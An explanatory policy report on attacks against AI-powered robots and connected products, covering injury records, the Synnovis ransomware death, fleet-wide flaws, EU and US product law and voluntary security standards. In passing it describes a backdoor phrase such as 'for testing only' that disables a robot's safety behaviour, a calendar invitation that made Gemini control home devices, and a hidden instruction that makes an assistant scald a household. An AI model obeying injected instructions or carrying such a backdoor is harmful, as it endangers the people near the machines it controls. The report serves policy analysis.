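Even a perfect database of flaws would not record attempted attacks, successful attacks or injuries. Each record shows that somebody found a way into a system, but not whether anyone else has used it or whether the affected machines work near people. The totals also depend on how hard researchers look. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 attacks on robots and related systems, and warns that such counts measure research attention, not the probability of an attack. A maker that pays for reports of flaws may have more records than one that ignores researchers, even if its robots are safer.

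Software can have many known flaws but few known attacks. Open Robotics, the organization behind the widely used Robot Operating System, has had 34 published flaws since 2020, according to *openrobotics Vulnerabilities*, a page on a site that collects such records. Working attack code is public for 22 of them, but none is in the US cybersecurity agency's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. This is only weak evidence that nobody has exploited them, because attacks can go unnoticed.

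### The record of injuries

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attack on an AI system physically injuring someone. Alarming headlines can come from laboratory demonstrations, such as the one described in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026).

Robots do hurt people without being hacked. *Robot v ruski trgovini napadel stranko* (2026), an article in the Slovenian technology magazine Monitor, describes two incidents. At a martial arts show in the Chinese city of Urumqi, a humanoid accidentally kicked a child in the stomach. In an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, a customer jokingly pushed a humanoid that had ignored his handshake, and seconds later it punched and kicked him until two employees restrained it. Many people suspect the Saratov incident was a publicity stunt because the shop published the video.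 Monitor does not attribute either incident to hacking.

The Saratov video also shows how easily an attack could go unrecognized. A stunt, a software fault and a stranger controlling the robot remotely might all look the same on film. Someone would have to examine the robot's logs to tell them apart, and few people would think to do that after an ordinary-looking accident. A poisoned medical model would be even harder to identify, since a tumor missed because of the poisoning would look like one missed through ordinary error.

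Collections of AI incidents don't fill this gap. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) quotes the largest figures, the Stanford AI Index's count of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It calls such numbers severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the legal thresholds for mandatory reporting are high. But the counts cover every sort of harm, and they may be rising simply because more people use AI and more journalists write about it.

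The AI Incident Database, a public collection, held 1,366 incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It includes alleged harms and near-harms as well as confirmed ones. Users can sort incidents by the attacker's intent, but this only partly isolates attacks on AI systems, because deliberate incidents also include deepfake scams, in which the attacker uses AI as a tool. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) studied this database and two similar ones. All three sets of incidents came from news reports, so injuries that no journalist hears about are likely to be missing from all of them.

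### A cyberattack that contributed to a death

Attacks on ordinary computers have already harmed patients. In early June 2024 the Russia-based criminal group Qilin attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. The group used ransomware, which typically locks computers until the victim pays. According to Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm*, two hospital trusts had to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures.

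A year later, one of the trusts, King's College Hospital, confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result (BBC, *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*). The trust withheld the other factors to protect the patient's confidentiality (The Record, *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death, says Britain's NHS*), so outsiders can't judge how much the delay mattered. Claims Journal (2025) calls this the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed a link between such an attack and a patient's death.

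The known harm grew as people investigated. In November 2024 the official figures listed 5 cases of moderate harm, 114 of low harm and none of severe. Later health service data obtained by Bloomberg included 2 severe and 11 moderate cases. By the time the trust confirmed the death, the Health Service Journal had counted nearly 600 incidents. Of these, 170 affected patients' care, with 1 case severe, 14 moderate and the rest low. The counts don't quite agree, but they all come from a health service whose staff record harm to patients as part of their job, whereas nobody has the job of recording harm from household robots.

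The attackers harmed patients by delaying blood test results, and didn't need to falsify any. A hospital that depends on an AI model to read scans or sort referrals could be harmed in the same way, even by attackers who didn't know it used one. The Synnovis attack is therefore good evidence that disabling a system can hurt the people who depend on it. It is much weaker evidence about the danger of altered road signs or poisoned training data, which make a system give wrong answers.

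It also suggests that the number of disruptions matters more than the danger of any single one. The 170 cases are about one for every 70 postponed appointments and procedures, although some may have involved family doctors' patients, who aren't counted in the postponement figures. Most delays did no recorded harm, but there were many of them because one laboratory company served a very large number of people.

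### Why a failure rate is a poor guide to attacks

Safety engineers often describe a rare danger by its failure rate. Suppose a company operates 10,000 robots for 2,000 hours a year each, and a dangerous random fault, such as a broken brake, occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in ten million hours of operation. The fleet works 20 million hours a year, so the company should expect 2 dangerous failures a year. They would probably affect different robots on different days, giving the company time to investigate one before the next happens.

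Now suppose that all the robots also share a software flaw. Each year there is a 1% chance that someone exploits it on a large scale, and the attack would reach half the fleet, because the other robots are offline or already have an update. The expected number of hijacked robots is 0.01 × 5,000, or 50 a year. That average is misleading, because in 99 years out of 100 no robots would be hijacked, and in the other year 5,000 would be hijacked at once.

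| | Random faults | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of robots affected per year | 2 | 50 |
| Robots affected in one event | 1 | 5,000 |
| Chance of a year without any | about 14% | 99% |
| Chance of ten years without any | about 2 in a billion | about 90% |

After ten years, the company would probably have seen about 20 broken brakes and no attacks. Its managers might reasonably conclude that brakes were the bigger problem, although the shared flaw affects 25 times as many robots on average.

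The difference widens because an attacker can choose when to strike. If someone is within reach of a robot for a tenth of its working hours, only about a tenth of the brake failures will endanger anyone, or one every five years. An attacker can wait until people are nearby. If he is attacking thousands of robots, he can't watch every camera, but he can start at the busiest time of day.

The 1% is the least reliable number in this example, because the company can't measure it in a test as it can with brakes. The chance also changes over time, and may fall to almost nothing when the company repairs the flaw.

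Safety engineers already deal with faults that a whole fleet shares, such as a software mistake present in every copy of a robot. They generally control these "systematic" faults through careful design and review, without assigning them a failure rate, and that approach suits security better than one based on failure rates. But an ordinary software mistake usually causes trouble only when circumstances happen to trigger it, perhaps in one robot this month and another the next, whereas an attacker can create those circumstances in every robot at once.

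Real fleets can be much larger than 10,000. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that the researcher who discovered the Shark vacuum flaw watched one region of Amazon's cloud for 24 hours and saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers. About 674,000 of those devices sent the kind of reply associated with the vulnerable command feature. He took control only of a vacuum he had bought, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

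Cloud accounts and servers are an attractive target because they give access to many machines, whereas a misleading sign affects only the robots that pass it. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) likewise predicts that attackers will target the login credentials, cloud services and update channels that control robots.

Some AI-specific weaknesses could spread just as widely, though. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, point out that developers often build a robot's model on a general-purpose one, and that a backdoor from the general-purpose model's training data can carry over to the robot's model. In their example, a harmless-looking phrase such as "for testing only" would switch off the robot's safety behavior. Robot developers often can't see all of the underlying model's training data, so several competing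 makers might unknowingly sell robots with the same backdoor.

Sharing also helps defenders. SharkNinja fixed the flaw for all its customers with one change to its cloud service, whereas a garage has to replace worn brakes one car at a time. This advantage depends on the maker finding the flaw before attackers do, or at least fixing it quickly.

### Two explanations for the missing injuries

The danger may be mostly hypothetical. IOActive (2026), a security firm, says its researchers found nearly 50 vulnerabilities in more than a dozen robots in 2017 and successfully attacked industrial robots designed to work alongside people. Nine years later, there is no confirmed injury from such an attack. Most criminals want money, and they would earn little by making a stranger's robot hit someone. Anyone who wants to hurt a particular person has simpler methods. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes the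 practical risk to most British households as small.

An attacker can injure people without wanting to, which weakens the argument from motive. Qilin told the BBC that it was "sorry" for the harm at Synnovis but "not to blame", and described the attack as political revenge. A gang that wanted only a ransom could likewise hurt residents by disabling the fleet of care robots they depended on.

Alternatively, there may have been too few exposed machines, for too short a time, to reveal the danger. Humanoids are only now becoming more common in shops and at public events. IOActive also thinks that hacking a robot no longer takes a specialist, and that manufacturers respond to reports no better than they did in 2017. If so, the record of the past nine years may understate the future risk.

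A clean record for the invented fleet would be weak evidence about the risk of rare attacks. Being 95% confident that the yearly chance of a mass attack was below 1% would take about 300 years of records without such an attack, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. Thirty similar fleets could provide those records in ten years, but only if they didn't share the same software or cloud service.

Robot vacuums and voice assistants have been in millions of homes for years. If attacks on them often put people in hospital, doctors and journalists would probably have noticed by now. The lack of reported injuries therefore suggests that attacks on these products rarely injure people, with some uncertainty about rare attacks on many machines at once. For humanoids and for AI systems in hospitals, the record is too short and too poorly investigated to support much of a conclusion either way.

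Better data could separate the two explanations. Makers would need to publish how many hours each type of machine works near people and how many takeovers they detect, including those that hurt nobody. Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on connected products, should supply some information about exploited flaws. After a serious injury, accident investigators would need access to the machine's logs to tell an intrusion from a fault. It would also help to know how many machines remain vulnerable a month or a year after a fix comes out.

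If the hours of exposure grew tenfold, and investigators who routinely checked the logs still found no injuries from attacks, the danger would look mostly hypothetical. If attackers took over a growing number of machines that can hurt people, that would suggest the danger is real, even before anyone was injured.

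## Whether the law treats an attack as a safety risk or a security risk

Regulators can act against a dangerous product before it injures anyone. That power matters here because there is still no confirmed injury from an attack on an AI system, but it has traditionally applied only to safety risks. Whether regulators can use it against a machine that strangers can hijack depends on whether the law treats the risk of an attack as a safety risk or a security risk.

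The classification first affects which risks the manufacturer has to assess. The EU's main consumer product safety law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the General Product Safety Regulation. It requires manufacturers to analyze a product's risks before selling it and to keep the paperwork for ten years in case an authority asks for it. If hacking counts as a safety risk, the analysis for a robot vacuum has to consider whether a stranger could take control of it, as well as whether its battery could overheat.

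The classification also affects which officials respond. National market surveillance authorities deal with unsafe products and can have them taken off sale. Problems that involve only security have usually gone to a cybersecurity agency, a data protection authority or the police, and these bodies can rarely order a recall. The Cyber Resilience Act will narrow that difference for connected products.

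Under the Regulation, a manufacturer with reason to believe that its product is dangerous must correct the problem immediately, by recall if necessary, and warn consumers and the authorities, even if no one has been injured. A risk is "serious" if it calls for rapid intervention, even when its effects are not immediate. Because attacks have no failure rate to measure, authorities have tended to act once someone has shown that an attack works.

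### The Commission's two answers in 2020

EU law was much vaguer before 2023. In February 2020, the European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* examined whether existing law suited AI, robots and connected products. The Commission concluded that product safety already covered every kind of risk arising from a product, including "cyber risks" and the loss of a connection. One of its examples was a connected fire alarm that goes offline and fails to warn anyone of a fire.

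The Commission also found that product safety law generally contained no specific, mandatory requirements against cyber threats to users' safety. The rules for medical devices, measuring instruments, radio equipment and vehicles had some security provisions. The EU's Cybersecurity Act offered voluntary certification for digital products.

Manufacturers therefore had a duty to consider attacks but little guidance on how to do so. They had to assess a product's intended and foreseeable uses and, under some laws, such as the one on machinery, its foreseeable misuse. According to the Commission, they could use experience with similar products, accident investigations and human behavior to judge what was foreseeable. An attack that nobody has tried has caused no accidents to investigate, so even a conscientious manufacturer could overlook it. The Commission suggested explicit provisions to protect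 users better and give companies more legal certainty.

To show that hacking could be a safety problem, the Commission cited two products from the EU's rapid alert system, through which national authorities warn each other about dangerous goods.

One was a children's smartwatch, the Enox Safe-KID-One, which Iceland reported in 2019. According to the alert, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Kids' Smart Watch Recalled Over Security Concerns*, the watch's app sent unencrypted data to a server that gave out information without checking who was asking. A stranger could find out where a child was, talk to the child through the watch, or make it call a number of the stranger's choice. The alert called for recalling the watch from its owners because it did not comply with the Radio Equipment Directive, an EU law on devices that use radio signals. Safety Gate (2019), the alert system's public record,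 lists the risk as serious but gives its type only as "other".

The Commission accepted that the watch would not harm a child directly, but it was concerned that a stranger could use the watch to get to the child, even though parents had bought it to keep the child safe. This is a broad view of a product's risk, because the stranger would still have to find the child and do the harm himself.

Enox called the decision "excessive" and appealed, according to the BBC's *Children's smartwatch recalled over data fears*. Enox's chief executive told Threatpost that a German regulator had passed the same watch in December 2018. The two countries may have tested different things, but conflicting results are unsurprising when the law has few explicit requirements to test against.

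The other product was a car radio in Jeep, Dodge and Chrysler models, the subject of a German alert in the European Commission's *Weekly overview report of notifications* (2015). Gaps in the radio's software could let outsiders into the car's connected control systems, and a malicious intruder could cause a road accident. The report classifies this vulnerability in the same way as two seat belt defects on the same weekly list, a Mercedes with its front belts on the wrong sides and a Tesla with a poorly connected belt tensioner. All three entries have the same risk level (serious), type of risk (injuries) and remedy (a voluntary recall).

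Both cases involved ordinary software flaws, so they don't show how an authority would treat an AI-specific vulnerability such as a misread road sign.

### Cybersecurity as part of a safe product

In December 2020 the Commission's justice department recommended an explicit link between cybersecurity and product safety. According to Product Safety Letter's *DG Justice Has Eight Safety Ideas for AI & Connected Products* (2021), the department also suggested trying to set minimum cybersecurity requirements, though it admitted that the right level would be hard to define.

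The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024, adopted the first idea. The factors its Article 6 lists for judging whether a product is safe now include cybersecurity features that guard against "external influences, including malicious third parties", if those influences could make the product less safe. The regulation's introductory recitals mention hacking as one way new technology can change an existing risk.

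For consumer products, this establishes that a hostile outsider can be a safety risk, but it does not set a minimum level of security. Security features are required only where the nature of the product calls for them, and they need only be "appropriate". A product also isn't dangerous merely because the maker could have made it safer.

If Daniel Swenson's vacuum were sold in the EU today, its maker and the authorities would have to take its badly guarded PIN into account. They might still decide that a light machine moving at walking pace could not hurt anyone badly enough to make the risk unacceptable. It would be harder to reach that conclusion about a hackable robot strong enough to knock someone over.

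The wording also seems broad enough to cover AI-specific attacks. An altered sign in front of a robot's camera is an external influence from a malicious third party, and the next item on the list is a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". It is less clear which security features would be enough, since no known defense reliably stops such attacks.

Article 6 also covers the effect of other products on the one under assessment, including separate items meant to control it. This is relevant to the calendar invitation that made Google's Gemini open the windows and switch on the boiler. Under the Regulation, a maker who expects people to connect a motorized window to an AI assistant has to consider what commands the assistant might send to the window.

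The Regulation mainly fills gaps left by more specific EU laws, which apply instead to the risks they address. It covers products that are meant for consumers or that consumers are likely to use, which leaves out most factory robots and surgical systems.

### A recall without a crash

The German alert about the car radio matches a US recall that began five months earlier. In July 2015 security researchers publicly demonstrated that they could take control of a Jeep remotely. NHTSA (2015), the US road safety regulator, received their report on 20 July. The demonstration was the only entry in the regulator's file, which listed no complaints, crashes or injuries.

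Fiat Chrysler's US company, FCA US, had already begun to deal with the flaw when NHTSA asked it on 21 July to turn its update campaign into a formal safety recall. According to FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, the company had released a software update on 16 July, and the mobile phone network closed the long-range wireless route into the cars on 22 July.

On 23 July FCA US filed a recall report covering about 1.4 million vehicles, although it did not think it had to. An internal committee had decided that day that the vulnerability was not a defect. In a chronology of the case, FCA US (2015) noted that many of the vehicles had been on the road for up to three years with no known case of unlawful remote access.

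US law requires a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, even if no accident has happened. NHTSA could therefore consider what the flaw made possible. The recall report describes an intruder entering the vehicle's internal network, manipulating its control systems and exposing people in or near the vehicle to "a potential risk of injury". The researchers had shown that an intruder could enter the network and manipulate the controls, and the risk of injury follows from that. NHTSA called the problem a "software security defect condition".

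FCA US's *Statement* (2015) emphasized that unauthorized remote manipulation of a vehicle is a crime. That matters when deciding whom to punish, but it doesn't make the car safer for its driver. The company's better argument was that it thought a block on the phone network had eliminated all known long-range risk before the recall began. But the flaw remained in the cars, and their owners relied on a phone company to keep the block in place.

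The case is a limited precedent because FCA US called the recall voluntary and never conceded that the flaw was a defect, so no court had to decide whether it was one. It does show that a regulator could get 1.4 million vehicles recalled based on one demonstration.

Treating the flaw as a safety matter also brought supervision after the fix. NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked and whether other vehicles had similar radios, and in August FCA US also recalled 7,810 Jeep Renegades. NHTSA's letter acknowledging that recall, *Radio Software Security Vulnerabilities* (2015), lists the affected component under "cybersecurity". The company had to report its progress every quarter, whereas regulators usually don't track how many owners have installed an ordinary software update. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that the company had fixed about 75% of the vehicles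 by its April 2016 report and 98.6% by July 2017.

### What the AI Act counts as a safety component

The AI Act uses the idea of safety for a different purpose, to decide which AI systems are high-risk and so must meet its main requirements. An AI system inside a regulated product, such as a lift or a gas boiler, is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. An AI system that is itself such a product, like some diagnostic software, can also be high-risk.

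The Act's robustness and cybersecurity requirements apply only to high-risk systems, so this classification determines whether the Act requires the provider to protect the system against attacks. In July 2026 the European Union's legislators described "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" as one of the risks inherent to AI systems that these requirements address.

The original 2024 text of Article 3(14) defined a safety component by either its purpose or the consequences of its failure. The definition covered any component that "fulfils a safety function for that product or AI system", as well as any component "the failure or malfunctioning of which endangers the health and safety" of people or puts property at risk.

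The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept both tests but narrowed the first. Under Article 3(14), a component now has a safety function only if its "intended purpose" is "to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety" or to property. According to recital 7, the provider determines that purpose, and systems intended solely for "user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience" or non-safety quality control do not have a safety function.

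A convenience feature can be a safety component. The new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of convenience, assistance and similar functions, but Article 6(1b) brings back any AI system "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety". The recital, read alone, might suggest that a convenience feature can never be a safety component, but a recital only helps to interpret an article and can't override it.

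Four imaginary AI functions in a gas boiler show how the tests work together.

| AI function | Is its purpose safety? | Would an ordinary failure endanger someone? | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects a lost flame and shuts off the gas | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Takes requests for hot water and can override the temperature limit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explains the household's energy use, on a separate computer | No | No | No |
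| Explains the household's energy use, on the computer that controls the burner | No | No, but an intruder could use it to reach the burner | Unclear |

The hot water assistant is a convenience feature that an attacker could use to hurt someone. If it reads the owner's messages, an attacker could hide an instruction in one of them to raise the water to a scalding temperature. The assistant is already a safety component under the failure test, because if it can be tricked into giving a dangerous command, it can also give one by mistake and endanger the household. It would therefore still qualify if the provider argued that nothing malfunctioned in the attack because the assistant followed an instruction as it was built to do.

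The same reasoning covers most adversarial inputs and prompt injections, because they work by making the model produce a wrong output. The reasoning applies less well when the attacker uses the AI system only to reach another system. The energy assistant's worst ordinary failure is a misleading chart. But if it shares a computer with the burner control, an intruder who exploits a flaw in the assistant's software could take control of the burner, much as the flaw in the Jeep's radio gave access to the car's control systems.

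It is debatable whether such a break-in counts as a "failure or malfunctioning" of the assistant. The Act aims for a high level of protection for health and safety, and its legislators clearly had attacks in mind, which favors a broad reading. But its definition of a serious incident favors a narrower one. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives that definition as "an incident or malfunctioning" that leads to certain kinds of harm. If "malfunctioning" covered everything that could go wrong, the drafters would hardly have needed the word "incident". A court is unlikely to settle this soon, because the three new paragraphs of Article 6 apply only from 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*.

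### Why the legislators narrowed the definition

The legislators said in recital 7 that the old definition left providers unsure whether their systems qualified, and risked classing systems as high-risk that were not dangerous enough. BISI's *AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks*, a think-tank analysis, links the wider package to weak business investment in the EU and to complaints that makers of regulated products faced two overlapping sets of rules. There is a reasonable case for the change, because the energy assistant on its own computer can't hurt anyone, and a full set of high-risk duties would make it more expensive without making the boiler safer.

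The objection to a purpose test is that it works less well for attacks than for ordinary faults. It handles ordinary faults fairly well because engineers usually know which parts of a machine are there to protect people. But an attacker looks for whichever part is easiest to get into, regardless of its intended purpose, and that may well be a convenience feature nobody designed with safety in mind. The provider also defines the intended purpose in its own instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, so it has some incentive to describe a borderline feature as a convenience.

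The failure test answers much of this objection because it doesn't depend on how the provider describes the feature, but people have to remember that the test exists. ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport, tells its members that the change clearly separates route optimization and driver comfort from safety-critical controls. Its summary mentions the exclusion for convenience features but not the exception for features whose failure would endanger someone. A reader relying on it could assume that a comfort feature like the Jeep's radio is automatically excluded.

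Under Article 6(1c), another of the new paragraphs, whether a product's AI is high-risk could depend on the distinction between safety and security. A product no longer meets the third-party assessment condition if it needs that assessment solely because of risks other than those to health and safety. The paragraph gives radio spectrum and electromagnetic interference as examples. Suppose a connected toy needed third-party assessment only because of its network security. If security is a separate kind of risk, the AI inside the toy would not be high-risk, even if its failure could hurt a child. If the assessors check security partly to protect the child, as the Commission's reasoning about the smartwatch would suggest, the toy would still meet the condition.

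The high-risk duties for AI in regulated products start on the same day in August 2028, but most of them will not apply directly to robots that count as machinery. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to the part of the AI Act where sector law takes over, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation by that date. For AI in consumer products outside the high-risk class, the General Product Safety Regulation still requires makers and authorities to consider malicious third parties where no more specific law covers the risk. This fallback does not apply to machines sold only to hospitals or factories.

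## Whether binding security rules are justified

The General Product Safety Regulation sets no minimum level of security for consumer products. Whether legislators should set one, for these products or for AI systems in general, depends first on whether makers would provide enough protection anyway. The usual economic argument that they would not runs as follows:

1. Buyers can't judge how secure a product is, so they won't pay extra for a more secure one.
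2. Many of the people an attack could injure are bystanders, who had no say in the purchase.
3. The maker doesn't bear the full cost of an attack.
4. Makers will therefore provide less protection than would be worth paying for if they took everyone's losses into account.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a maker has 10,000 robots in use, and that each year there is a 1% chance of a mass attack causing £5 million of harm. A measure that would stop the attack costs £2 per robot per year, or £20,000 a year in total. On average it prevents £50,000 of harm a year, so it is worth having. But if the maker would lose only £1 million of the £5 million, in refunds and lost sales, the measure saves the maker an average of £10,000 a year. A maker interested only in profit won't pay for it, and a law requiring it would leave people better off by an average of £30,000 a year.

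The result depends on how well the measure works. If it stopped only 30% of attacks, it would prevent £15,000 of harm at a cost of £20,000, so the law would waste money. The argument therefore supports a duty to check who owns a robot before handing over its secret key, because that check is cheap and works. It gives much less support to a duty to install a prompt injection filter that attackers can evade by rewording their prompts.

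### Evidence for the premises

The evidence that buyers can't judge security is fairly good. In the UK government technology department's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2026), 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and only 24% of those had any security practices for managing its risks. Just 15% of all businesses reviewed the risks posed by their immediate suppliers, though 48% of large ones did. Many of these businesses may use AI only for office work, so those that run dangerous machines may be more careful. But a household buying a robot vacuum is unlikely to investigate more thoroughly than a company with an IT department. Even a careful buyer could be misled, since poisoned medical models did about as well as clean ones on the usual tests.

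Firms that sell security for AI systems give a similar account in DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), which covers 50 of them. When clients showed little interest, the sellers mostly said that those clients did not see security as a priority, underestimated the likelihood or impact of a breach, or thought they already had enough protection. This is weaker evidence, because few sellers answered the question and all of them want clients to buy more.

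The share of victims who are bystanders depends on the product. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice is its user, but a patient on crutches did not choose the hospital's delivery robot. The patients harmed by the Synnovis attack had not chosen the laboratory either. The sellers in DSIT's survey said interested clients mostly wanted to prevent data breaches, disruption to their services and attacks through suppliers. Those are largely losses to the clients themselves, as one would expect if buyers give little weight to bystanders.

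The third premise is the least certain, because it depends on liability law. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, argues that until regulators assign liability, market pressure will push companies to release products quickly at the expense of safety. That is an opinion, but *Summary of Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, also says that AI developers often don't prioritize security. Makers bear some of the cost of poor security, as Fiat Chrysler did when it recalled 1.4 million vehicles. If courts made them pay for all the harm, the robot company in the example would buy the measure without a rule requiring it.

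### Whether punishing attackers would be enough

If fear of prison stopped people from attacking AI systems, makers would have much less to protect against. For that to work, the criminal law has to cover the attack and the police have to find the attacker.

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) considered whether the act covers someone who fools a machine without breaking into it. In one hypothetical case, an engineer at a driverless car company discovers how to deface a stop sign so that a car speeds up. The company's founder takes his own cars off the road and defaces the signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars misses a sign and hits another vehicle, injuring someone.

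The Act punishes anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damages a protected computer without authorization. Courts interpret "protected computer" so broadly that the car would almost certainly qualify. A prosecutor could argue that the sign transmitted information to the car's camera. Courts have been generous to prosecutors when public safety is at stake. In *United States v. Mitra*, for example, a court accepted that jamming a police and emergency radio system counted as a transmission. The Act would also almost certainly apply if the founder had caused the same crash by hacking the car's software.

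The founder's lawyer could reply that he did not bypass any security measure, and that repainting something in the street is not a transmission in the ordinary sense. The car's detector was also undamaged, since it processed an image as its makers had built it to. In *United States v. Kane*, a man found that pressing a poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it declare him the winner. The court did not apply the Act because he had not circumvented any security.

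Calo and colleagues conclude that the answer is unclear, and that reading the Act broadly would have its own dangers. A court that convicted the founder might find it hard to acquit someone who wears makeup to confuse a facial recognition camera, because both present a model with a misleading image. The Act also has no exception for research, so people who test AI systems for weaknesses might stop for fear of prosecution.

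Later work has not settled the question. CSET's summary, which follows a July 2022 workshop, still describes "significant ambiguity" in how the law covers attacks on AI. According to SC Media, speakers in a talk at the Black Hat security conference thought the legal position varied widely between types of attack. The US Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* probably helps the founder a little. The case concerned a police officer who misused a database, but the court remarked that the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technical harms such as corrupted files.

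The founder would probably not escape punishment, since damaging road signs and injuring people are crimes under other laws. The ambiguity matters more for makers' duties. The Act creates no liability for designing or selling a vulnerable product. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, pursues companies with poor security, but in those cases it has assumed an intruder who breaks in. If fooling a machine isn't hacking, a maker may have no clear duty to guard against it. Calo and colleagues suggest that the Commission could treat poor resistance to known tricks as a separate unfair practice. This would require makers to guard against altered signs without extending the criminal law to people who wear unusual makeup.

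A clearer criminal law would do little to help the police find attackers. Someone who puts a sticker on a sign leaves no login record, and the gang behind the Synnovis attack is based in Russia. The police often don't hear about an attack. In DSIT's breaches survey, only 40% of businesses that had identified a breach or attack reported the most disruptive one to anyone outside the organization.

### Whether voluntary standards would be enough

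The UK has tried to improve AI security without legislation. DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles that cover a system's life from design to disposal. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but the code is voluntary, so a company does not break the law by ignoring a requirement. It applies mainly to developers, organizations that run AI systems and those that control the data. Companies that sell models without developing or deploying them are mostly outside its scope.

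DSIT then took the code to ETSI, a European standards organization, which published a specification based on it in April 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* counts 72 provisions. ETSI adopted a revised version as a full European standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. The standard remains voluntary. Its Estonian entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related EU directive or regulation, so there is no sign that following the standard gives a presumption of compliance with EU law.

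Several provisions in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) address the attacks that ordinary security rules miss. Developers and operators have to:

- give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, which would limit what a hijacked home assistant could do
- test every system for security before release, preferably with independent testers
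- record where public training data came from and when they obtained it, so that they can check whether a poisoned web page was in it
- tell operators about threats that the developer can't resolve, so that operators can warn users
- supply security updates "where possible", and have a plan for when it isn't.

The standard also requires developers and operators to design AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Nobody knows how to do that reliably, and ETSI concedes elsewhere in the document that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems whatever controls a company applies.

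Another provision shows why a voluntary standard can't fully answer the economic argument. It requires operators to consider, among other things, the cost "in line with their corporate risk tolerance" when choosing controls. A hospital or a robot company may tolerate a risk that falls mainly on other people, so it could follow this provision and still leave bystanders with too little protection.

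It is hard to tell how many developers follow the code or the standard. Of the 50 AI security sellers surveyed, 92% knew of the code and half referred to it when creating or selling services. Those who knew of it expected it to have a moderate influence on their work, with an average rating of 6.1 on a scale of 1 to 10. But these companies sell protection, so their familiarity with the code is weak evidence about the companies that build robots or medical software. Some respondents who expected a strong influence said their services already matched the code, so a company can follow it without having changed anything.

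Cyber Essentials, an older UK certificate for basic computer security, suggests that companies, especially small ones, may be slow to adopt a voluntary scheme. DSIT's breaches survey found that 5% of businesses held the certificate, up from 3% a year earlier. Among large businesses, 35% held it. A larger share of all businesses, 24%, reported having controls in all five areas the certificate covers, but most had not adopted all of these basics.

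### NIST's unfinished guidance

In the United States, NIST is developing two sets of guidance, one of which, the Cyber AI Profile, applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. KPMG describes the preliminary draft as voluntary and says it focuses on securing AI systems, using AI for defense and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first area concerns attacks on AI systems. The agency held a workshop in January 2026 and was still discussing priorities and "standard practices" with outside experts on 28 April, according to the slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026).

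The second set adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls, to AI systems. In January 2026, NIST released an annotated outline of one part for discussion. According to the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project's name changed on 20 October, after an executive order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

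Voluntary guidance can become binding through government contracts. Congress has directed the Pentagon to create a security assessment framework for the AI it buys, and Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* says the Pentagon will probably draw on NIST's work. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, says the UK is moving toward using procurement and product regulation to improve security. Procurement rules give companies that want to sell to the government a reason to comply, but a maker of cheap household robots may never bid for a government contract.

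### Comiter's proposal for mandatory compliance

Comiter (2019), in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, proposed making compliance with a security program compulsory for government uses of AI, for companies selling AI to the government, and for private uses where an attack could have severe consequences for society or public safety, such as self-driving cars. Compliance would be optional for all other uses, to avoid holding back innovation. Existing agencies would enforce the rules in their own sectors, so the road safety regulator might handle cars.

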